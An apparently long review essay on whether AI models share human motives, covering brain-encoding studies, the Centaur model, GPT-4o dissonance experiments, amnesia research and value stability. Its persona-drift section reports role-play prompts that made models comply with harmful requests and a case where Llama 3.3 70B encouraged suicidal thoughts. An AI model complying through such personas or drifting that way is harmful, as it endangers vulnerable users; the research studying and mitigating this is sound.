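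No model matched the patterns as closely as people's brains matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest overall scores, did poorly for most areas. Encoding models built on them predicted V1 and later visual areas about equally well. This makes them useful for predicting brain activity, but it suggests that they do not work like any one of those areas. Höfling and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Drew Linsley and colleagues suggesting that gains in the performance of vision models no longer bring them closer to the brain.

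Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied an even stricter set of tests to language models. To count as aligned, a model had to do four things:

- It had to predict brain activity better than controls such as random features or the model's own activations shifted in time.
- It had to reproduce the pattern of relationships between parts of the brain.
- It had to lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed one kind of information, such as grammatical boundaries.
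- Its score had to approach the level at which brain recordings match each other.

None of the 146 comparisons in the final analysis passed any of the four tests, but the analysis was narrow. Jia's six models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and 134 of the comparisons came from a single dataset. In an earlier stage of the analysis, only 35 of 414 raw correlations between predicted and recorded activity were above zero. Because the models mostly failed to predict brain activity at all in these data, the study provides little evidence about whether the clearer matches in other studies would survive the same controls. The tests may also be too strict. When Jia used recordings from one brain in place of a model, they passed the test of relationships in one dataset and failed it in another. Only an artificial signal that Jia had planted in simulated data passed all four tests.

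A network can predict brain activity very well and still work differently from the brain. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that other researchers had trained to predict the responses of neurons in mice watching videos. The network's middle stage, which has recurrent connections, resembled the mouse's visual cortex fairly closely. Its early stage contained groups of units that stayed active whatever the pattern or direction of movement, unlike anything in the mouse's retina. Its last stages predicted accurately by combining many specialised features, which Bertram and colleagues consider biologically implausible. If even a network trained directly on neural recordings works only partly like the brain, a match that arises as a by-product of learning to predict text is weaker evidence still of shared mechanisms.

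### Brain areas involved in valuation

The most relevant recordings for neuro-inspired alignment would come from brain areas that help determine what people want, but most studies have concentrated on other areas. Höfling and colleagues analysed the visual cortex, and Rahbar used voxels from the brain's language network.

Shen and colleagues covered the whole cortex and found that language models matched the "limbic" network particularly well. In the map they used, "limbic" refers to cortex on the underside of the frontal lobes and at the front of the temporal lobes, although people often associate the word with emotion and with structures deep in the brain. The network includes the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps represent how much an option is worth. But the orbitofrontal cortex also carries information about what things are, and the people in the scanner were looking at photographs,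 not choosing between options.

Yang and colleagues found that BERT predicted activity below the cortex, in the amygdala, which responds to threats and rewards, and in the caudate and putamen, which receive dopamine and help select actions. BERT also predicted activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, another area involved in valuation. Researchers have thus found weak but reliable matches between language models and some of the brain's valuation areas.

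These matches are poor evidence of shared motives. *The Little Prince* contains a dangerous snake, a beloved rose and a sad farewell, and we would expect the amygdala to respond to such passages. Any model that separates frightening or affectionate words from neutral ones could then predict some of the amygdala's activity. FastText has no motives, since it is essentially a long list of words with a fixed vector for each. It also separates these words, and across the whole brain it predicted activity at least as well as BERT did.

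Neither study covers the hypothalamus. There seems to be no published comparison between a language model and recordings from this region, although Byrnes gives it a central role in producing human motives. Ordinary fMRI would be poorly suited to such a comparison. The voxels in the scans that Yang and colleagues used were almost 4 millimetres wide, so a single voxel would mix signals from many groups of cells with different functions. Neuroscientists could distinguish the cells that drive hunger in mice from their neighbours only by targeting particular cell types.

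Some other comparisons are more relevant to motivation. Researchers have compared Centaur, the model post-trained on human responses, with brain scans of people making choices for rewards. The work on dopamine and temporal difference learning is more relevant still, because it compares the activity of neurons with a quantity that has a specified role in the theory of learning, and experimenters have activated those neurons to see what animals learn. An encoding model, by contrast, can use any mixture of a network's activations that happens to vary with the brain recording.

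### The same world and different wants

A network can represent the world as people do without wanting what people want. A pest controller and a conservationist may have very similar knowledge of how rats live, where they nest and what frightens them, but one uses it to kill rats and the other to protect them. If both listened to a description of a rat's nest, their brain scans would probably match closely in the areas that process language.

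The way researchers calculate noise ceilings makes this problem worse. When they base the ceiling on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, disagreements between those people about politics, religion and the treatment of animals may not lower it much. A network could therefore get a perfect score without researchers being able to tell from its activity which of these people's values it shared, or whether it had any.

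Standard methods can also remove the signals that matter most for motivation. Researchers often reduce noise by averaging recordings over repeated presentations of the same item, or over many people. Suppose an area responds to a picture of bread with a strength of 10 when someone is hungry and 2 when they are full. The average is 6. A network that always predicts 6 would match the averaged data perfectly, but the averaging would have removed the effect of hunger, which distinguishes wanting bread from recognising it.

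Similar representations in brains and networks support Carlsmith's view that training on human writing gives a model human-like concepts, around which human-like preferences could form. They also count against the strongest version of the architecture objection, which holds that a system built so differently from a brain could not represent the world in anything like the way people do.

Researchers could use representational similarity analysis to test part of Millidge's account of empathy, in which a system must represent its own experiences and other people's in overlapping ways. They would compare distances between activations within a single network, such as those for "my plan failed" and "her plan failed". The finding that the same emotion vectors work for Claude, the user and fictional characters suggests some overlap. But overlap would not be enough on Millidge's account, because a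 system must attach value to its own failures before it can extend that value to other people's.

Researchers could compare motives more directly by keeping the pictures the same and changing what people need. They could scan volunteers looking at photographs of food before and after a meal, and use a model's activations to try to predict how each brain area's response changes. If the model's only input is captions of the photographs, its activations would be the same both times and would predict no change. The researchers could then add to the input that the viewer had not eaten since yesterday, and test whether the activations shifted as the brain's did. Even a good match might only mean that the model had learned from human writing how hunger changes people's interest in food.

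## Language models as subjects in human psychology experiments

Another way to look for human-like motives is to give a language model and people the same psychology experiment and compare their choices. This measures behaviour directly, but their choices can match for several reasons. Suppose three people take a personality test for a job and get the same high score for conscientiousness. One is conscientious, another imagines how a conscientious person would answer, and the third has read a guide that lists the best answers. They will probably behave differently once they have the job.

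A language model could match people's choices in an experiment because it shares the mechanism behind them, because it imitates how people write and behave, or because its training data described the experiment and its results. Researchers could most confidently apply findings about human motives to models if models and people shared the mechanism.

### Ten million human choices

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments in this collection, called Psych-101, concern learning and decision-making. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions and, for each trial, the events and the person's response.

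They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the responses. The training left the original weights unchanged and added a small number of new ones. If a layer of the original model turns an input **X** into **XW**, the adapted layer produces

**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂

Here **W** is the table of original weights, **L**₁ and **L**₂ are narrow tables of new weights, and α sets how much the new weights count. If **W** has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights, while **L**₁ and **L**₂ together hold only 131,072 at the researchers' chosen width of 8. Across the whole model, the number of new weights was 0.15% of the number of original weights. Only errors in predicting human responses affected the training. Binz and colleagues named the resulting model Centaur.

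They scored the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, averaged over choices. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. For comparison, they also scored the original Llama and models psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
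| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story in which the task was set | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options (three) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the choice a participant actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. For the three-option task, the psychologists' model had to use settings fitted to a two-option task, which partly explains its poor score.

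The test with a new story used the two-step task, which Centaur's critics have also studied. Participants choose one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On arrival, they choose one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Suppose a ship that usually flies to the blue planet lands on the red one, and an alien there gives the participant treasure. A participant who repeats whatever preceded a reward will take the same ship again, while one who plans will take the other ship, because it is more likely to fly to the red planet.

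People differ in how much they plan. When Centaur played the game by itself, with its own choices fed back to it, the amount of planning varied over a similar range across runs. Centaur also predicted people's choices when the game's story involved magic carpets instead of spaceships, although its training data contained only the spaceship version. In another experiment, it predicted human strategies in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, and the original human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

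Binz and colleagues conclude that Centaur captures human behaviour across many domains, and they describe turning it into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. The results are much less informative about motivation, since Centaur could predict which ship a participant would choose when searching for treasure without itself wanting treasure. If the researchers had trained it on people trying to avoid treasure, the same procedure would have produced a model that avoided treasure too.

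### What Centaur's critics tested

In 2025, Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. They replaced the description of a task with an order to choose a particular option. A cooperative participant would obey, but Centaur still tended to predict the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It may have relied on patterns in those choices, which help predict ordinary participants but not people who have received different orders.

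Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked at tasks that people find hard. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could reproduce far longer lists. The likely reason, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), is that Centaur can look back at any part of the session's text, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory and forget them unless they keep them in mind.

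LAPITHS is a method for judging whether human-like performance reflects human-like processes. As part of it, Da Pelo and colleagues gave the two-step task to five general models not fine-tuned on Psych-101: Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models predicted human choices with scores between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. The difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Centaur was not statistically significant.

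But these models had access to a file listing which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, information that human participants could not know and Centaur's predictions did not use. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current outcomes, the scores worsened to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, hardly better than guessing. They also estimated probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from Centaur, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

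The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary language models can easily equal Centaur, but it does support the critics' more general argument that a good score is not enough to identify the process that produced it. Looking up where the treasure is predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur did, even though it has little in common with learning from experience.

A similar problem affects their comparison with brain scans. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's activations predicted brain activity during the two-step task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues instead showed general models a sample pattern and asked them to write down the expected activity in 14 brain regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with the recorded patterns, while the highest correlation for Centaur was about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that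 these figures measure different things. If some regions are always more active than others during the task, a model can score well by copying the sample, without predicting how activity changes from one trial to the next. The result is a good reason to distrust high correlations between patterns, but it doesn't show that general models match the brain as well as Centaur does.

Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur against the processes people are thought to use in the two-step task. Centaur got credit for retaining information between a choice and its outcome, but none for learning from each outcome as it happens, planning with knowledge of the routes, or having a limited memory. Its overall plausibility score was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

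Da Pelo and colleagues' conclusion about memory seems right, but their conclusions about learning and planning are less secure. Centaur's weights do not change during the task, but a transformer can still adjust its behaviour in response to earlier outcomes in its context. Da Pelo and colleagues inferred that Centaur does not plan from its lack of an explicit planning mechanism, and did not examine its activations. A network can learn procedures in training that nobody designed, and some of Centaur's simulated choices looked like the result of planning.

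### An essay about Putin

Centaur was trained to make human-like choices, so a human motive would be more surprising in a model that developers had trained for other purposes. Psychologists have long known that people change their opinions to fit what they have done. Someone who opposes a tax but agrees to write an essay in its favour, as a favour to a researcher, often likes the tax better afterwards. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, the conflict between opinion and behaviour is uncomfortable, and changing the opinion relieves the discomfort. People who are ordered to write the essay change their minds much less, because the order explains why they wrote it.

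Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the same effect. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated statistical topic. After each essay, the researchers announced a new task and asked the model to ignore the essay and answer four questions with its "true perceptions" of Putin. Its ratings shifted strongly toward the view in the essay it had just written.

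This might happen simply because favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. The second study, with 900 conversations, therefore varied whether the model had a choice. In half the conversations, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. Psychologists usually create an impression of choice this way in human experiments. The table gives the average ratings of Putin, measured in standard deviations from the overall average.

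| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In praise of Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

When the model was ordered to write its essay, praising Putin raised the rating by 0.946 compared with the unrelated essay. When it had a choice, praising him raised the rating by 1.236, which is 31% more. Choice also increased the effect of criticising him by 34%, from 0.813 to 1.086. To check whether the model had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the quality and positivity of the 600 essays about Putin. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

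They conclude that GPT-4o has "kernels" of a human-like drive for consistency and something that functions like a sense of self. They do not think it feels discomfort or is conscious, and they describe the effect as most likely a form of mimicry.

### How human-like was the effect?

Lehr and colleagues emphasise that the effects were much larger than those in human experiments. They measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For the essays in praise of Putin, *d* was 2.01 when the model was ordered to write them and 2.75 when it was given a choice.

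These figures exaggerate how far the model's opinion moved compared with people's. People's opinions of a politician vary widely, while repeated conversations with one model tend to produce similar answers. If people and the model both moved by half a point on a seven-point scale, with standard deviations of 1.5 points for people and 0.25 for the model, *d* would be 0.33 for people and 2 for the model.

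The pattern across conditions is more informative than the size of the effect. About three-quarters of the shift remained when the model was ordered to write, whereas people who are ordered to write usually change their minds little. Lehr and colleagues accept that ordinary effects of earlier text may explain those three-quarters, so the case for dissonance depends on the remaining quarter.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study, but GPT-4o wrote the essay in only some of the conversations. In the others, the researchers supplied it in the user's message. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both cases. People have no reason to feel inconsistent about an essay that someone else wrote, so dissonance probably isn't needed to explain most of the original effect.

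But Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether the model was offered a choice, so they did not test the finding on which Lehr and colleagues mainly rely. They argue more generally that everything a language model writes depends on the text in its context, and that small changes in wording can have large and unexpected effects. Adding the phrase "freely choose" could be one such change. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain why the phrase strengthened the effect of both essays, as it does in people. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had never claimed more than mimicry, and that new data invalidated the evidence against them.

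The finding from the choice experiment applies to one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a model released in 2026.

### Where models and people differ

If models had human motives, we would expect them to share people's mistakes and inconsistencies as well as their typical answers, but several studies have found important differences between models and people.

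In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared people with models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on moral dilemmas. People often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, which people did not. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. Someone who cared about the outcome would answer the two questions differently. Comparisons between models with and without fine-tuning suggested that chatbot training caused the biases.

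In the same year, Sarah Schröder and colleagues made small changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning, such as whether a child is left at home with or without a babysitter. People changed their judgements much more than the models did, and even Centaur departed from human answers. The models may have responded to how much the new sentence resembled a familiar one. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's moral answers can change when only the wording does, and can also fail to reflect a real change in meaning.

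Models also make different reasoning mistakes than people do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models tasks that psychologists use to reveal human biases. The models often answered incorrectly, but many of their errors differed from those people make. They also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. Comparing only average accuracy would not reveal either difference.

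In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, GPT-4 and human participants both did worst on open-ended questions. People became less confident as the questions became harder, but GPT-4 remained highly confident throughout. Comparing only which questions were difficult would make the two look alike, even though the signal people use to judge when to be careful seemed hardly to work in GPT-4.

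All of these studies tested models that are now outdated, so newer models may not make the same mistakes. The failures still show that giving the same answers as people on standard questions is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because several of these models would have looked human-like on a narrower test.

### Testing the explanations on cognitive dissonance

The effect of choice on GPT-4o's opinion of Putin could come from memorised studies, from imitation or from a mechanism like the human one, and each explanation suggests a different experiment.

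GPT-4o could plausibly have been reproducing memorised studies, because Lehr and colleagues used a standard procedure with its standard wording. The model's training data very probably included descriptions of that procedure and the finding that choice increases attitude change. Those descriptions would also have included the finding that people who write under orders change their minds little. GPT-4o's opinion moved a lot under orders, so if it was reproducing the published result, it reproduced only part of it.

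A new task with the same structure would be a better test. Researchers could invent two brands of garden hose, have the model write an advertisement for one of them, either by choice or under orders, and later ask it to rate both. They would avoid phrases from the published experiments, such as "freely choose". If choice no longer affected the ratings, the model had probably recognised the original experiment. Recall of that experiment would be a poor explanation for an effect that remained.

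Models with public training data would allow a more direct check. Da Pelo and colleagues note that Meta has not disclosed exactly what data it used to train Llama 3.1. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes smaller versions of Centaur, some of which start from OLMo, a family of models with public pretraining text. Researchers could search that text for each experiment and compare how well the models predict people's behavior in experiments that appear there and in those that don't.

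A model could imitate the human effect without having read about any experiment. People often defend their own decisions in writing, whether about a car, a career or a vote, but seldom defend what someone forced them to do. A model that learned this pattern would write more favourably about Putin after text in which it had chosen to praise him. If so, the effect should depend on how the text describes the person who chose.

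Researchers could test this by telling the model that a student called Maria wrote the essay, either freely or under orders, and asking it to predict her opinion of Putin. They could then add that Maria is a champion debater who enjoys arguing for positions she rejects. If the model is imitating, the effect of choice should be about as large for Maria as for the model itself, and should shrink when she is described as a debater. It should also shrink if the instructions give the assistant a debater's character. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related comparison in eight models by varying whether an answer is attributed to the model itself.

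Imitation fits the results so far best, in the sense that it requires the fewest extra assumptions. It explains why choice matters at all, and ordinary effects of context explain why the ratings also move without choice.

A shared mechanism would require something in the model that functions as discomfort does in people. In a 1974 experiment, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave participants a harmless pill before having them write an essay against their own views. Those who believed the pill would make them tense changed their opinions less, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. An equivalent experiment on a model would have to change the model's internal activity.

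Researchers would first need a model with accessible activations that shows the effect of choice. They could look for a direction in its activations that is stronger after a freely chosen essay than after an ordered one, and subtract it while the model rates Putin. If the ratings fell to the level seen after ordered essays, that direction would help cause the effect. They would then ask the model to predict Maria's opinion with the same direction removed. If its predictions about Maria did not change, the model would have a process specific to its own choices, like the human mechanism. If the effect of choice disappeared for Maria too, the model would probably be using one representation for every character, as Claude does with its emotion vectors, and imitation would remain the better explanation.

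Even a process specific to the model's own choices might differ from the human one. Lehr and colleagues cite studies that found similar consistency effects in monkeys and rats, so the human mechanism may be older than language. A language model must have acquired its version through training. Researchers would still have to show that the two respond the same way to experimental manipulations such as Zanna and Cooper's pill.

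## Separate conversations, parallel copies and missing memory: whether values can be stable

To find out whether choice affected GPT-4o's opinion of Putin, Lehr and colleagues held 900 separate conversations with it and analysed them much as psychologists would analyse data from 900 participants. All the conversations ran on the same model, and nothing carried over from one to another. The study could therefore be described as testing one subject 900 times and erasing its memory each time, or as testing 900 subjects with the same history. This matters for neuro-inspired alignment because predictions about people usually assume that a person's values will be much the same next week as they are today.

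### What lasts and what disappears

Training sets a model's weights, and using the model does not change them. Developers copy the weights onto many machines, which together run a huge number of conversations at once. Each running copy in one conversation or task is called an instance.

An instance's context consists of the text so far and any instructions from the developer. A program can recompute the stored attention keys and values from this context, so the context is in effect the instance's only memory. Unlike a person's life, a conversation can split into two that share a past, as happens when a user edits an earlier message and asks for a new reply.

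Developers have added forms of memory that outlast a conversation. ChatGPT, for example, can save a note that a user is allergic to nuts, which a program can insert into later conversations. As of 2026, agents that work on a project for hours commonly keep progress notes in files. When the text becomes too long for the context window, the model writes a summary to replace the older part.

These memory features work more like a handover document than like human memory. A new instance reads the notes as a new employee would read a predecessor's. The notes may record a decision but omit the reason for it, and anyone with access to the file can change them. The model's weights stay the same unless developers build systems that keep learning during deployment.

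### The objection from one continuous life

According to this objection, human values stay stable because each person has a single remembered life. People remember their promises and meet those they have let down, who remember too. A bookkeeper who helps one client hide income and reports another for doing the same may feel a need to explain the difference. Two instances of a model could do both at the same moment, and neither would know what the other had done. If the objection is right, findings about people's lasting motives don't apply to a model, because nothing keeps its values stable from one conversation to the next.

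John Locke argued in 1689 that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of past actions, which philosophers usually take to mean memory of them. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, retells Thomas Reid's reply. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard and later becomes an officer, then a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers the officer's victory but not the flogging. On Locke's account, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

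Reid's argument is about identity, but alignment requires only stable priorities. Whether stable priorities depend on memory is partly an empirical question, and people with amnesia provide some evidence.

### People who have lost their past

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of events one has experienced, from semantic memory, the knowledge of facts. D.B., a 79-year-old man, lost his episodic memory when his heart stopped and his brain went without oxygen. He could not recall anything he had ever done, and he no longer knew what year he was born. Klein and his colleagues twice asked him to rate how well a list of personality traits described him. His two sets of ratings were consistent with each other and agreed with his daughter's ratings of him.

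D.B. did much worse when he rated his daughter. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, report that his ratings of her did not correlate significantly with her ratings of herself. He had therefore kept something specific to judging himself, not just a general ability to judge character.

K.C. lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he was thrill-seeking and extroverted before the accident and reserved afterwards. This makes him a poor example of character surviving amnesia, but the memory loss may not have caused the change, because the accident also damaged other brain areas, including the amygdala. His case does show that someone can know what they are like without remembering anything they have done. More than ten years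 after the accident, his ratings of himself matched his mother's description of his personality at that time, but not her description of his earlier one.

K.C. also had orderly preferences. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* that he valued rewards less the longer he would have to wait for them, to a degree within the normal range, even though he could not imagine his own future.

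Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that such a patient, when asked whether he is independent, might judge by imagining a problem and noticing what he feels inclined to do. If this is right, the brain stores the inclination separately from any record of acting on it. A language model would need to store its values in the same way for them to be stable, since its weights can make it inclined to act in a certain way but keep no record of its earlier conversations.

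The evidence from patients is mixed, though. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., who had lost memories of his past and was less certain than other people about his own traits. Episodic memory depends heavily on the hippocampus, and damage there can also affect moral judgement. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that patients with such damage were less willing than healthy people to accept harmful actions in difficult personal dilemmas. The groups did not differ on easier dilemmas or non-moral questions.

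Memory also seems to matter for acquiring preferences. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a gambling task in which healthy people gradually come to prefer the card decks that pay best in the long run. Patients with hippocampal damage never developed this preference, even when they could choose their next card without delay.

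A deployed model acquires its preferences in training, so it is more like an adult who has lost their memory than a child who grows up without one. To that extent, the cases of D.B. and K.C. are evidence against the objection. But each patient had one body and lived among people who remembered them from day to day. Their cases are therefore evidence about missing memory, but provide very little about parallel copies or about what happens when nobody holds a person to account.

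### Moral change in dementia

Most of these studies tested what patients knew about themselves, not whether their values had stayed the same. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, came closer to testing values by asking people who had known a patient before and after the disease began. The 248 respondents, mostly patients' partners, came from online support groups for three conditions. Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory. Frontotemporal dementia often reduces empathy, honesty and concern for social rules. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement and served as a comparison.

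The respondents rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits, and the researchers compared the 15 traits most related to morality with the 15 least related. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how much the patient still seemed the same person underneath. The average was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar extent.

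In a statistical model that held the other symptoms constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived change of identity. Language problems had a smaller effect, of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in the least moral traits had no measurable effect.

These figures describe how patients seem to others. The same person rated the patient's morals and identity, so a partner who felt they were living with a stranger might have judged the patient's behaviour more harshly. The study still supports the view that memory and moral character can fail separately. If so, a model's lack of memory is not enough to show that its values are unstable, and researchers have to measure the values themselves.

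### The same questionnaire after different conversations

We would not expect a conversation about chess to change what someone values most. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether the same is true of 21 models of the time, including versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For models that had no instruction to play a character, the method was as follows:

1. The model exchanged a few messages with another instance that played a human user. They discussed grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess.
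2. The researchers then put a question from a standard 40-item values questionnaire to the model. They did this separately for each question, always starting from the same point in the conversation.
3. They used the answers to rank ten values, such as benevolence, security and power.
4. They calculated the correlation between the rankings after each pair of topics.

A rank correlation of 1 means the values were in the same order after both conversations. If every value swapped places with a neighbour (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation would still be 0.94. If only the first and last values swapped places, it would fall to 0.02.

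| Who answered | Average correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained for chat | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 70B, without chat training | 0.17 |
| People at ages 10 and 12 | 0.66 |
| People at ages 20 and 28 | 0.59 |

The human figures come from earlier studies that followed the same people for years, whereas the models were tested only across changes of conversation topic. Kovač and colleagues therefore warn that a high score does not show that a model's values are as stable as a person's. A low score is more informative, because it means that even a brief conversation was enough to rearrange the model's priorities.

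The researchers asked each question separately, so no answer could influence another. In effect, each questionnaire combined answers from 40 instances. The best models' scores suggest that instances with the same weights can express similar priorities without communicating.

When models played characters from Tolkien's books, the researchers also measured whether the characters kept their order on each value, for instance whether Gandalf remained more benevolent than another character whatever the topic. The best model scored 0.43, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 for groups of real people. Its score fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as conversations grew from 3 messages to 43. But each character's own ranking of the ten values remained highly stable, only a little less so than the model's ranking when it played no character. The characters were becoming more alike, and Kovač and colleagues suspect this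 is because models are trained to be assistants.

Answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to behaviour. The researchers had the characters decide how many of ten coins to give a beggar. More benevolent characters tended to give more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for the best model. People's self-descriptions can be wrong too. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, described her personality as it had been before her illness. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes this to damage to her semantic memory, which kept her from updating what she knew about herself.

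All 21 models are now old, and newer ones can be very consistent in some of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, for example, in the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, but the choice was easy because one of the two tasks was planning a mass poisoning. Consistency on more closely balanced choices, such as whether to put honesty before kindness, would be better evidence of stable priorities.

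A model with fixed weights does not change over months or years, but developers replace it with newer versions. The values of a product that someone relies on may therefore change suddenly, even though its name stays the same. Kovač and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 released a few months apart, and the newer one was slightly less stable in all their experiments.

### Drift away from the assistant

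Questionnaires measure what a model writes, but researchers can also track its persona through its activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions as themselves and as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the ordinary assistant. The position of a reply's activations along the resulting direction indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

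The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. All three models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with programming or writing. They moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or questioned the model about its own nature. The pattern was the same whichever of three other models played the user.

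Drift could build up gradually or reflect what the user has just written. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message. If so, drift is more like the way a person's manner changes with the company they are in than a lasting change of character, and we would expect a request for help with a spreadsheet to bring the assistant back. The evidence for this is indirect, because users' messages are themselves partly shaped by the earlier conversation.

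Distance from the assistant persona is also an imperfect measure of bad values. In another test, a model answered an innocuous question in character and then received a harmful request. The further it had been from the assistant persona, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the model complied more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, though the two characters were about equally far from the assistant persona.

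Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. At certain layers, a program changes the activations *h* by

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant direction, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. At position 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 2, the minimum is −3, so the program adds 3*v*, which brings the position back to 5.

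The researchers tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, while the same requests without a character did so at most 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models they tested, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, emotional intelligence and following instructions.

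A model can also drift dangerously when no one is trying to trick it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced the harm in this case too. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. Capping keeps a model closer to that persona, whether the persona's values are good or bad.

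### What would have the values?

Whether these results count as instability depends on whether the values are supposed to belong to the weights or to the persona. A model that answers kindly as Gandalf and cruelly as Sauron has no fixed values if they belong to the weights, but has only played two characters well if they belong to the persona.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a particular conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. The hardware is a poor candidate because one machine can serve many conversations at once, and different machines can produce successive replies in the same conversation. Chalmers says these entities have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which lets him discuss what they seem to want without first settling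 whether they have minds.

Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this account focuses on the mechanics of conversations and leaves out experience. The omission would be serious in a theory of consciousness but matters less for alignment, because a quasi-desire to deceive a user could do as much damage as a real one.

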